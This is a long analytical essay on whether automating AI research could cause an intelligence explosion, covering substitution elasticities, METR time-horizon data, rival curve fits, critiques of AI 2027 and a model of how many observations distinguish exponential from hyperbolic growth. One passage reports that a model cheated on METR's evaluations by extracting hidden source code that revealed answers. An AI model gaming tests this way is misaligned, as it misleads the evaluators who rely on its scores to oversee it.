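The threefold reduction assumes that labour and compute can partly replace each other. Economists often express the parameter ρ from the previous section as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the pace of progress has a ceiling. The calculations above use σ = 1, which gives each input a fixed weight.

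Whitfill and Wu worked out what each case implies for the loop in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If σ is above 1, the usual condition r > 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's weight must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If they did, even a fixed human workforce could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

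They then estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

Whitfill and Wu's other model assumes that experiments must grow with the largest AI models to remain useful. It divides a company's research compute by the compute used to train its leading models, which gives the number of large experiments the company can run. With that one change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

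Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain why that model fits 98% of the variation. They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

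The evidence for substitution is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which crosses the threshold, though they describe the results as qualitatively similar. The 27 observations also come from only four companies, all responding to the same fall in hardware prices.

We can expect some substitution because more researchers could design experiments more carefully, discard weak ideas before testing them, and learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* adds that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI systems could keep shortening both.

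That helps if the experiments can stay the same while algorithms improve, but not if each experiment has to use a fixed fraction of the compute needed to train a leading model. In that case, better algorithms make a given amount of compute more useful for both the experiments and the leading model, but don't change how many experiments fit on the company's computers. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this will work for new methods.

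### Experiments that would tell

More data on company totals are unlikely to settle the question, because staff, compute and software have grown together. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and measuring how much they improve an algorithm. Whitfill and Wu also planned randomised trials to estimate σ.

Such a trial should vary labour as well as compute. The table shows how much research effort would rise if a team received more labour but no more compute, starting from equal weights on the two inputs. The value 0.83 corresponds to the assumption behind the thirtyfold ceiling in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*

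| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 6.0 times |
| 0.67 | 2.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

With ten times the labour, the results on either side of the threshold differ only slightly, and ordinary variation between research teams could easily hide the difference. A hundredfold increase separates them much better. No company could hire that many people for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents on a fixed budget for experiments. The agents would have to do the whole job, including choosing what to test, or the result would apply only to the tasks they could handle.

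Compute that runs the agents also has to be counted separately from compute that runs their experiments. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Those figures would replace the guessed weight of 0.67 with a measurement, although a spending share shows an input's true weight only if the company spends efficiently.

Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If small runs reliably identify the best methods, a fixed stock of computers can support many more useful experiments. They would separately measure how much apparent software progress comes from better training data, which the usual equation leaves out. If most of it does, extra researchers may achieve less than previously estimated, unless AI systems can produce or select better data themselves.

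*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* approaches the problem from the other end by calculating how much a better model has to raise research output. In its rough 2026 calibration, Anthropic would have reached self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. A company could test this directly by randomly assigning the two models to research teams. The paper reports almost no evidence on this productivity gain so far, because studies of AI assistance usually measure how much faster people finish particular tasks. A large gain on coding tasks could still mean a small gain in research output if the experiments take just as long.

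The hardest methods to test are those that may work only at the largest scale. Testing one requires enough compute to train a leading model, so only a handful of companies could do it, and each test would take up computers they could otherwise use to build their next product.

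## Hyperbolic and rival curves fitted to AI capability

Until companies run such experiments, the main place to look for acceleration is the record of how fast AI systems have improved. If a feedback loop is already speeding up research, measurements of AI ability should rise faster than exponentially. Several people have looked for this pattern, mostly in one series of measurements, and fitted hyperbolas, exponentials and S-curves to nearly the same points.

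### How METR measures a time horizon

The series comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, set out the formula that METR fits to each model's results, which simplifies to

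p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β describes how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. With h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of 4-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes.

Estimating h accurately requires tasks both shorter and longer than h, and long tasks are scarce. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more. People had completed 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated how long a person would need for the other 26.

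The table gives METR's values for some leading models on the enlarged collection. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which she wrote after joining METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
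| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 720 | 318 to 3,960 |

Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Even if the value for Opus 4.5 were exact, the interval for Opus 4.6 would be consistent with anything from no growth to a doubling every three weeks. The newest points are the least certain, yet they matter most for deciding whether a curve bends upwards. METR (2026) described even the enlarged collection as "nearly saturated", because the best models could already do most of its tasks.

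Cheating by models adds another uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities still followed an exponential, but models did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, for example, its staff considered none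 of the designs useful.

### Three doubling times from one series

METR's doubling time depends on where the calculation starts. In January 2026 it was 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Hyperbolic growth would shorten the doubling time in this way, but all three periods include the models released since 2024, so a single change of pace that year would produce the same pattern.

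The choice of tasks also affects the curvature. On the old tasks, the last two doubling times were 165 and 109 days. When METR changed the tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35%. The horizon therefore grew 26-fold between those two models on the old tasks and 61-fold on the new ones. METR thinks the trend differs slightly because the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

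Lewis (2026) raises a more general objection in *General capability*. Claiming that AI ability is growing exponentially requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer, and no such scale exists. Time horizons and benchmark scores measure related things, but a trend can look straight on one and curved on another.

This weakens claims about AI ability in general, but it doesn't prevent anyone from asking which curve the time horizon itself follows.

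### Two fits that used different methods

METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola in its original paper, and the exponential fitted best. In 2025 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI, reached the opposite conclusion from METR's data. The contributor used the formula that von Foerster and colleagues had fitted to population,

H = A/(t1 − t)^q

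where H is the time horizon, t1 is the date when it becomes infinite and q is 1/b. With q = 2, and therefore b = 0.5, the hyperbola had a total squared error of 0.21, compared with 1.29 for the exponential. The contributor suggested that something like a singularity might be near.

A second contributor read the published code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the time horizons but the exponential to their logarithms. The code then compared both curves with the untransformed horizons.

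The two methods give the data points different weights. On the old tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes and GPT-4's was 5.4 minutes. A 10% error for GPT-5 is 14 minutes, while a 50% error for GPT-4 is less than 3 minutes. Squaring the errors makes the first count about 26 times as much as the second, so the newest models largely determine a fit to the horizons. A fit to the logarithms gives equal percentage errors equal weight, and its curve will usually miss the newest models by more minutes.

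The second contributor then fitted both curves by both methods.

| Curve | Total error when fitted to the horizons | Total error when fitted to their logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.11 | 1.29 |
| Hyperbola | 0.21 | about 6.9 |

The exponential has the smaller error in each column. The first contributor agreed that the original comparison was a mistake and corrected the post.

A rough calculation shows why this hyperbola fits the whole record poorly. At 80% success, the horizon rose 750-fold, from about 2 seconds for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. A hyperbola with b = 0.5 grows that much when the time left before it reaches infinity shrinks by a factor of 27, the square root of 750. To pass through both points, it would have to reach infinity about ten weeks after GPT-5's release.

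The result counts against strong curvature, but not against every hyperbola. If b is fitted freely, a hyperbola will always fit at least about as well as the exponential, because b can be almost zero.

The second contributor also tried two other curves. A double exponential, which accelerates without a singularity, looked almost the same as the exponential over the data and had a similar error. An S-curve had a smaller error but more adjustable constants. The three curves make very different predictions, and the contributor advised against using any of them to forecast far ahead.

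### The shrinking doublings in AI 2027

A forecast can also assume acceleration instead of estimating it from the data. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. In the forecast behind it, Eli Lifland and a colleague each gave about 40% probability to a version in which every doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

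This is hyperbolic growth with b of about 0.15, because 2^(−0.15) is 0.9. If the latest doubling took D months, the next ones take 0.9D, 0.81D and so on, for a total of 9D. In general, the time left is D·(1 − s)/s, where s is the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks.

| Each doubling takes | Growth exponent b | Time left, in multiples of the latest doubling | Time left if the latest doubling took four months |
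|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less time | 0.32 | 4 | 1.3 years |
| 15% less time | 0.23 | 5.7 | 1.9 years |
| 10% less time | 0.15 | 9 | 3 years |
| 5% less time | 0.07 | 19 | 6.3 years |
| 1% less time | 0.01 | 99 | 33 years |
| the same time | 0 | infinite | never |

The forecasters treated the 10% as exact. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticised this in a long review of their method and code, because so much of the forecast depends on that number. The caption of a graph that accompanied the scenario gave 15% instead, which brings the singularity more than a third closer.

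When doublings shrink this way, the current time horizon hardly affects the forecast. The forecast started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, so the horizon became infinite after 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. titotal pointed out that the date would be the same if the horizon started at a nanosecond.

The required level of ability also matters less on the shrinking schedule. Lifland assumed that AI would match the best human programmers at a horizon of ten years, and his colleague assumed 1.5 months. These thresholds differ by a factor of 80, or about six doublings. Those doublings take 28 months if each lasts 4.5 months, but less than 8 months on the shrinking schedule.

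Their arguments for the curve were brief. One was that people seem to find it easier to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. Titotal doubted that this holds for AI, because it has far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from. Another was that progress has been faster since 2024, but this might also be a single change of pace or a temporary gain.

The forecasters also mentioned that AI systems better than people at everything might have infinite time horizons, but they did not fully endorse the idea. A model has an infinite horizon if its success rate stays above 50% however long the task is. Suppose a model has a fixed chance c of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. Its 50% horizon is then about 0.69/c hours. If developers reduce c by the same percentage every year, the horizon grows exponentially. If they reduce c by the same amount every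 year, the reciprocal of the horizon falls linearly, and the horizon becomes infinite when c reaches zero. The last mistakes are usually the hardest to remove, so there is little reason to expect the second case.

The full forecast also accelerated because it assumed that better AI speeds up research, and it applied this assumption to every curve, including the one labelled exponential. When titotal ran the equation for this speedup backwards, the result implied that research was already about 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated a gain of 3% to 30%.

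To show how little METR's data constrain the choice of curve, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them. In one, each doubling took 8.4% less time than the last. In the other, the growth rate rose steadily but never became infinite. Both fitted the data equally well, but by 2030 the first reached an infinite time horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

Lifland read titotal's critique before publication and accepted several points. He agreed to remove one argument for acceleration and acknowledged that the graph didn't represent the model's output. His revised model of June 2025 also allowed for uncertainty in how fast doubling times shrink, though he still disagreed with titotal about the overall method.

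Data since then have been mixed for the original scenario. One reader in a LessWrong discussion, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the scenario, whose curve reached four hours at the end of 2025. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the curve was only a few months early. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which complicates the comparison.

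By late 2026, however, the original curve had reached tasks that take people months. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models could do tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. The authors have since updated their forecasts. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, said that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming "in 2027 after all" (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

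### An S-curve that had already turned

Ge and colleagues made the opposite claim about the same series. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that its inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

A logistic S-curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. On METR's old tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. A curve with its turning point in June should therefore be at about 100 minutes that month and never rise much above 200.

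The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison has the same flaw as the original one on LessWrong, because Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the minutes, while METR had fitted the exponential to their logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two aren't directly comparable. Refitting the exponential to the minutes could only lower its error, and the S-curve also has an extra adjustable constant.

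They offer a reason to expect a slowdown. In their second model, a language model's ability is the product of two technologies, the basic model and the extra training that turns it into a reasoning model. Each follows its own S-curve.

When the contributions of several technologies are multiplied together, their growth rates add. If three technologies each contribute 30% growth a year, total capability grows by about 90% a year (with continuous compounding). When one levels off, the growth rate drops to 60%, then to 30% after the next, and finally to zero. Growth continues at its old pace only if new technologies replace the old ones. In the fitted model, the basic technology passed its turning point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026.

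The simple S-curve failed almost immediately. METR's January 2026 table already put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though the interval still included 200. The interval for Opus 4.6, released in February, starts at 318 minutes, well above the ceiling. Scott Alexander, who also helped write *AI 2027*, shows in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that the next model after the analysis was far above the curve.

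The paper appeared as a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, under the firmer title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the aim stated in its abstract is still to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. The failed curve does not refute this more modest claim. The two-technology model is also harder to reject, because a new technology could explain any later growth.

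Alexander argues that, without a detailed model, one should expect a trend to last about as long as it already has. He dates the present trend to 2019, which makes it seven years old, and calculates a 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, chance that it ends within two years. If the trend instead began with the faster progress of 2024, it is about two and a half years old, and the same formula gives 2/(2.5 + 2), or 44%. The rule is a useful reply to people who assume that growth must stop now, but using it requires deciding when the trend began, which is one of the things the curve-fitters disagree about.

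### Five measures and one upward curve

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, looked beyond time horizons. The essay is partly a joke, with a countdown to the millisecond, but it describes its method openly. Pedersen fitted the hyperbola k/(T − t) + c to five measures:

- scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge
- the amount of AI text a dollar buys, on a logarithmic scale
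- the time between major model releases
- the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI

When Pedersen fitted all five measures with a single date T, the best date was always the latest one the search allowed, because the hyperbola gets closer to a straight line as T gets later, and straight lines fitted the data best. When Pedersen examined each measure separately, only the count of papers gave a definite date, in 2034. Pedersen concluded that excitement about AI was accelerating while AI itself improved steadily.

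The first four measures are poor tests of that. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, Copilot's share had only two data points, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth.

The paper count doesn't show a singularity either, because this method, like the straight line through 1/Y, gives a finite date even for exponential growth. The hyperbola can match an exponential's bend near the middle of the data if the date T is 2/g years after that point, where g is the growth rate. If the number of papers doubled every three years, T would be almost nine years after the middle of the data.

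### One speed-up or continuing acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score, so it depends less on METR's few long tasks. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year.

Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on this index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubled every seven and a half months before the change and every four months after it. METR's own series shows a similar speedup.

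The fitted curves don't show whether AI progress kept speeding up. A single lasting increase in the growth rate can look like hyperbolic growth, as the Industrial Revolution can in economic data. The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 is one possible cause of such an increase.

If progress has been steady since the step, the index should have kept rising at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.

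This looks like slight acceleration, but the two versions may not be comparable. Suppose the index rose by 28 points in the two years to October 2026. If every doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last, the index would have risen by about 16 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 under steady growth. The gap between the two versions of the index is therefore about as large as the difference between a curve with a singularity and one without.

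The best evidence for continuing acceleration comes from a single company. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

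In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says the line on the graph suddenly got about twice as steep around October 2025. Together with the change in 2024, that would make two accelerations in two years, which is closer to what a hyperbola predicts.

However, the two changes come from different indexes. The 2024 change appears in the best score across all companies, while the 2025 change appears in Anthropic's models. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

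*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that Anthropic's unreleased models are decisive evidence that the pace is still rising. The data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived. Adding the unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9, but both values lie well inside the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the increase by itself is weak evidence that the pace is still rising.

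METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look exceptional. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't test other curves on that evidence.

### Time horizons for real work

A time horizon measured inside a laboratory might be better evidence about the feedback loop, because it covers the work that AI systems would have to take over. OpenAI began publishing success rates on its researchers' actual tasks in September 2026. Naam read the first data as flat in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published that month.

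The results in OpenAI's November update no longer look flat. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Naam still concludes that AI's performance on real work lags far behind the forecasts. He calculates that AI agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR's trend, extended with Epoch AI's index, gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest.

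Part of this result depends on choosing 80%. METR's formula can turn OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons if we treat the two groups of tasks as three and six hours long.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% time horizon on real work grew almost as fast as it did on METR's tests, but the 80% horizon barely grew. In this calculation, the agents got much better at long tasks but only slightly more reliable at short ones, which lowers β and slows the growth of the 80% horizon.

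The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the formula from tasks lasting hours to tasks lasting minutes. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI warned that its staff may have given agents different work as the models improved. The agents improved faster than these figures suggest if staff handed over harder tasks, and more slowly if staff learned to choose tasks that suit the agents.

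## How many observations would distinguish the curves

The fits to AI capability disagreed partly because the series are short and their newest points are the least certain. In an October 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Li and colleagues calculated how many observations would be enough to distinguish the curves under ideal conditions. If each improvement doubles the quality of AI software, an observer has to see nine improvements. By then, about 9% of the time originally expected before the singularity is left.

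### An ideal observer

In their model, improvements arrive one at a time at random moments, and each multiplies software quality by the same factor. The observer sees every improvement from a known starting date and has to choose between two explanations:

- Improvements arrive at a constant average rate, so growth is exponential.
- Each improvement raises the arrival rate by the same percentage, so growth is hyperbolic.

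Li and colleagues made the observer's task as easy as they could. The observer knows the starting rate and exactly how quickly it would rise under the second explanation, and decides only once, after a number of improvements fixed in advance. A real observer should therefore need at least as many observations.

Distinguishing the curves is still hard because random waiting times vary widely. If improvements come every 4.5 months on average, one wait in five lasts less than a month and one in nine lasts more than ten months, so a short wait could be a sign of acceleration or just luck.

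### Why evidence grows with the cube

Suppose each improvement raises the natural logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ. After k improvements, the log rates under the two explanations differ by kℓ. The first few waits between improvements are almost useless for distinguishing the explanations because the rates are still nearly equal.

When the difference is small, the evidence from the kth wait is proportional to the square of the difference, k²ℓ². The squares from 1 to n² sum to roughly n³/3, so the total evidence is proportional to ℓ²n³, and doubling the number of improvements multiplies it by eight.

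To keep the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a real acceleration both at or below α, the observer needs a fixed amount of evidence. The number of improvements required is therefore

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. At 5% error, z is 1.645 and the constant in front of ℓ^(−2/3) is about 3.19. Reducing the error to 1% takes only 26% more improvements, because later waits carry so much more evidence. If ℓ is eight times smaller, the observer needs four times as many.

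### The case of doublings

If each improvement raises quality by a proportion h, then

ℓ = (λ − β)·ln(1 + h)

The central estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* give λ − β = 0.39. For improvements that double quality, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.693 = 0.27, so each wait is on average 76% as long as the one before.

The formula gives 3.19 × 0.27^(−2/3) = 7.6, or eight improvements after rounding up. The formula is accurate only for very small ℓ, so Li and colleagues also calculated the number exactly. By that calculation, the error is 6.4% after eight improvements and 3.3% after nine, so the observer needs nine.

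The expected time to the singularity also shrinks by 24% with each doubling. After nine doublings, e^(−0.27 × 9), or 8.8%, of the original expected time remains. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average, the expected total is 19 months, of which the nine doublings take 17.3 and 1.7 remain. By then, software is 512 times as good as at the start, and doublings arrive 11 times as fast. The observer therefore confirms the explosion only after the tenfold speed-up that the model was meant to help people anticipate.

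Smaller improvements give much earlier warning. The table uses the same growth rate at the start and a 5% error.

| Gain from each improvement | Needed, by the formula | Needed, exactly | Software quality at the decision | Average months until the decision | Average months left | Share of expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 130 | 3.6 times | 6.6 | 10.1 | 60% |
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 17 times | 11.4 | 5.6 | 33% |
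| 100% | 8 | 9 | 512 times | 17.3 | 1.7 | 9% |
| 900% | 3 | 5 | 100,000 times | 24.9 | 0.3 | 1% |

An observer of 1% improvements needs 130 of them, but they arrive in less than seven months, by which time progress has sped up by only two-thirds. The advantage of recording still smaller improvements grows slowly. To distinguish the curves with 90% of the time left, the observer would have to record about 3,000 improvements of less than 0.01% each.

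The length of the warning thus depends heavily on h, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that h has no direct counterpart in real data. They also show that combining observations cannot reduce the number needed. A record of model releases, each of which bundles many changes, is therefore no more informative than a log of the individual changes.

### Why the remaining time stays uncertain

Even for an observer who knew every parameter, the uncertainty about the date would shrink only in proportion to the time left. After each improvement, the rest of the process is a copy of the whole process with every wait shortened by the same percentage.

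If progress comes in doublings, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37% of its expected value. That is seven months at the start, when the expected remaining time is 19 months, and about 19 days after the ninth doubling, when it is 1.7 months. With 1% improvements, the standard deviation is always 4.4% of the expected remaining time, because a sum of many short waits is more predictable than a sum of a few long ones.

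This limits how long anyone can wait before responding. Suppose a safety measure takes 12 months to prepare and must be ready before the singularity with 95% probability. If each improvement is a doubling, Li and colleagues find that preparation has to begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the example, the expected doubling time is already 4.5 months when AI systems take over all research, so preparation would have to begin before then. After the ninth doubling, only a measure that takes less than 26 days to prepare would be ready in time with that probability.

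### When the exponent may be close to zero

Real forecasters also have to estimate the growth exponent b, which is λ − β in this model. A value close to zero puts the singularity very far away, which is why the average waiting time in the earlier calculation was infinite although the median was only 17 months. Even if a singularity is certain, the average is infinite whenever the probability density of b does not fall to zero as b approaches zero.

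Under the illustrative distribution behind that calculation, the chance of waiting longer than t months is about 8.7/t when t is large, which is 3.6% for twenty years. Time spent waiting between years 10 and 20 adds about six months to the average wait, time between years 20 and 40 adds another six, and each further doubling adds six more, so the average is infinite. A median and a few probabilities are therefore more useful than an expected date.

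A small exponent is also harder to detect. If b were 0.039 instead of 0.39, the formula would require about 35 doublings instead of eight. With the same initial growth rate, the 35 doublings would take almost nine years.

### What real observers lack

An observer who doesn't know the starting rate has to estimate it from the same waiting times, so only changes within the record count as evidence. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that such an observer needs 1.59 times as many improvements. For doublings, the formula then gives about 12 improvements, with roughly three weeks left on average.

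If the observer doesn't know ℓ either, no fixed number of improvements is enough to detect every possible acceleration, because a sufficiently small ℓ looks just like steady growth. So the observer has to decide in advance how small an acceleration is worth detecting. Acceleration may also begin at an unknown date, and repeating the test after every improvement raises the chance of a false alarm.

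Actual records of AI progress don't contain clean, independent events either. Companies copy one another's methods, so a single discovery can raise several models' scores. More computing power can also speed up improvements without help from AI researchers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, called Claude Mythos "just a single data point" and noted that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain its results.

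*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives some idea of how much noise in the data matters. It combines many benchmarks into one capability scale and uses simulated scores to test whether an observer could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations without one. Li and colleagues' calculation allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would raise the probability of one from 50% to only 72%. On real scores, the method estimated that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just below its threshold of 2.

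The choice of rival curves matters for history too. To reject a constant growth rate, the formula requires about four doublings with b = 1 and about six with Roodman's estimate of 0.55. World population has doubled about 11 times since 10,000 BC, which would be enough if those doublings were accurately dated. But both sides of the historical dispute already reject a constant growth rate, and the calculation does not consider the single jump that Garfinkel proposed.

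It also leaves out accelerating curves without a singularity, such as the one Ord describes, in which each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. If this curve starts with the same acceleration as the hyperbola, a rough calculation with the same approximation suggests that telling them apart would take about 13 doublings instead of eight. On the hyperbola, less than three weeks would then remain on average before the singularity. A fixed deployment delay creates a similar problem because it removes the singularity while growth still accelerates.

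Better records would help with some of this. Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, used simulated data to develop tests for superexponential AI progress and acknowledged that suitable real data over time were not yet available. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that the available data are mostly benchmarks, which may not reflect how much research companies have automated. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* proposes placing auditors inside the companies and requiring reports on automation and the pace of progress. Auditors could record each improvement and the computing power and staff behind it. This would provide more observations and help separate the effect of the feedback loop from that of extra spending.

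### When no acceleration is visible

Failing to detect acceleration is weak evidence against it until the observer has seen enough improvements. If the improvements are doublings, the first four take 12.6 of the expected 19 months. After those four, even the best test with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss a real acceleration about five times in six. If steady and accelerating growth were equally likely beforehand, a negative result would raise the probability of steady growth to only 53%. After nine doublings, when the false-alarm and miss rates are both 3.3%, a negative result would raise it to 97%.

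The test uses only the observed arrival times, but a forecaster can also use knowledge of what drives progress. In particular, a forecaster can estimate the strength of a feedback loop before the loop starts to accelerate growth. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* does this by estimating r. Software growth could be steady while humans still do most of the research and become explosive after full automation, so waiting for growth to accelerate would mean ignoring useful evidence.

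*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to the wider economy. In its model, advances in one research field help others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

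Knowledge of the mechanism matters most when observations are scarce. If acceleration is real, the first four doublings typically multiply the odds in its favour by only about 1.5. A forecaster who started at 75% would move to 82%, and one who started at 10% would move to 14%. Their disagreement would still come almost entirely from their views of the mechanism. Those views also need evidence, but the estimates of r rest on few data points and change when researchers count computing power as an input.
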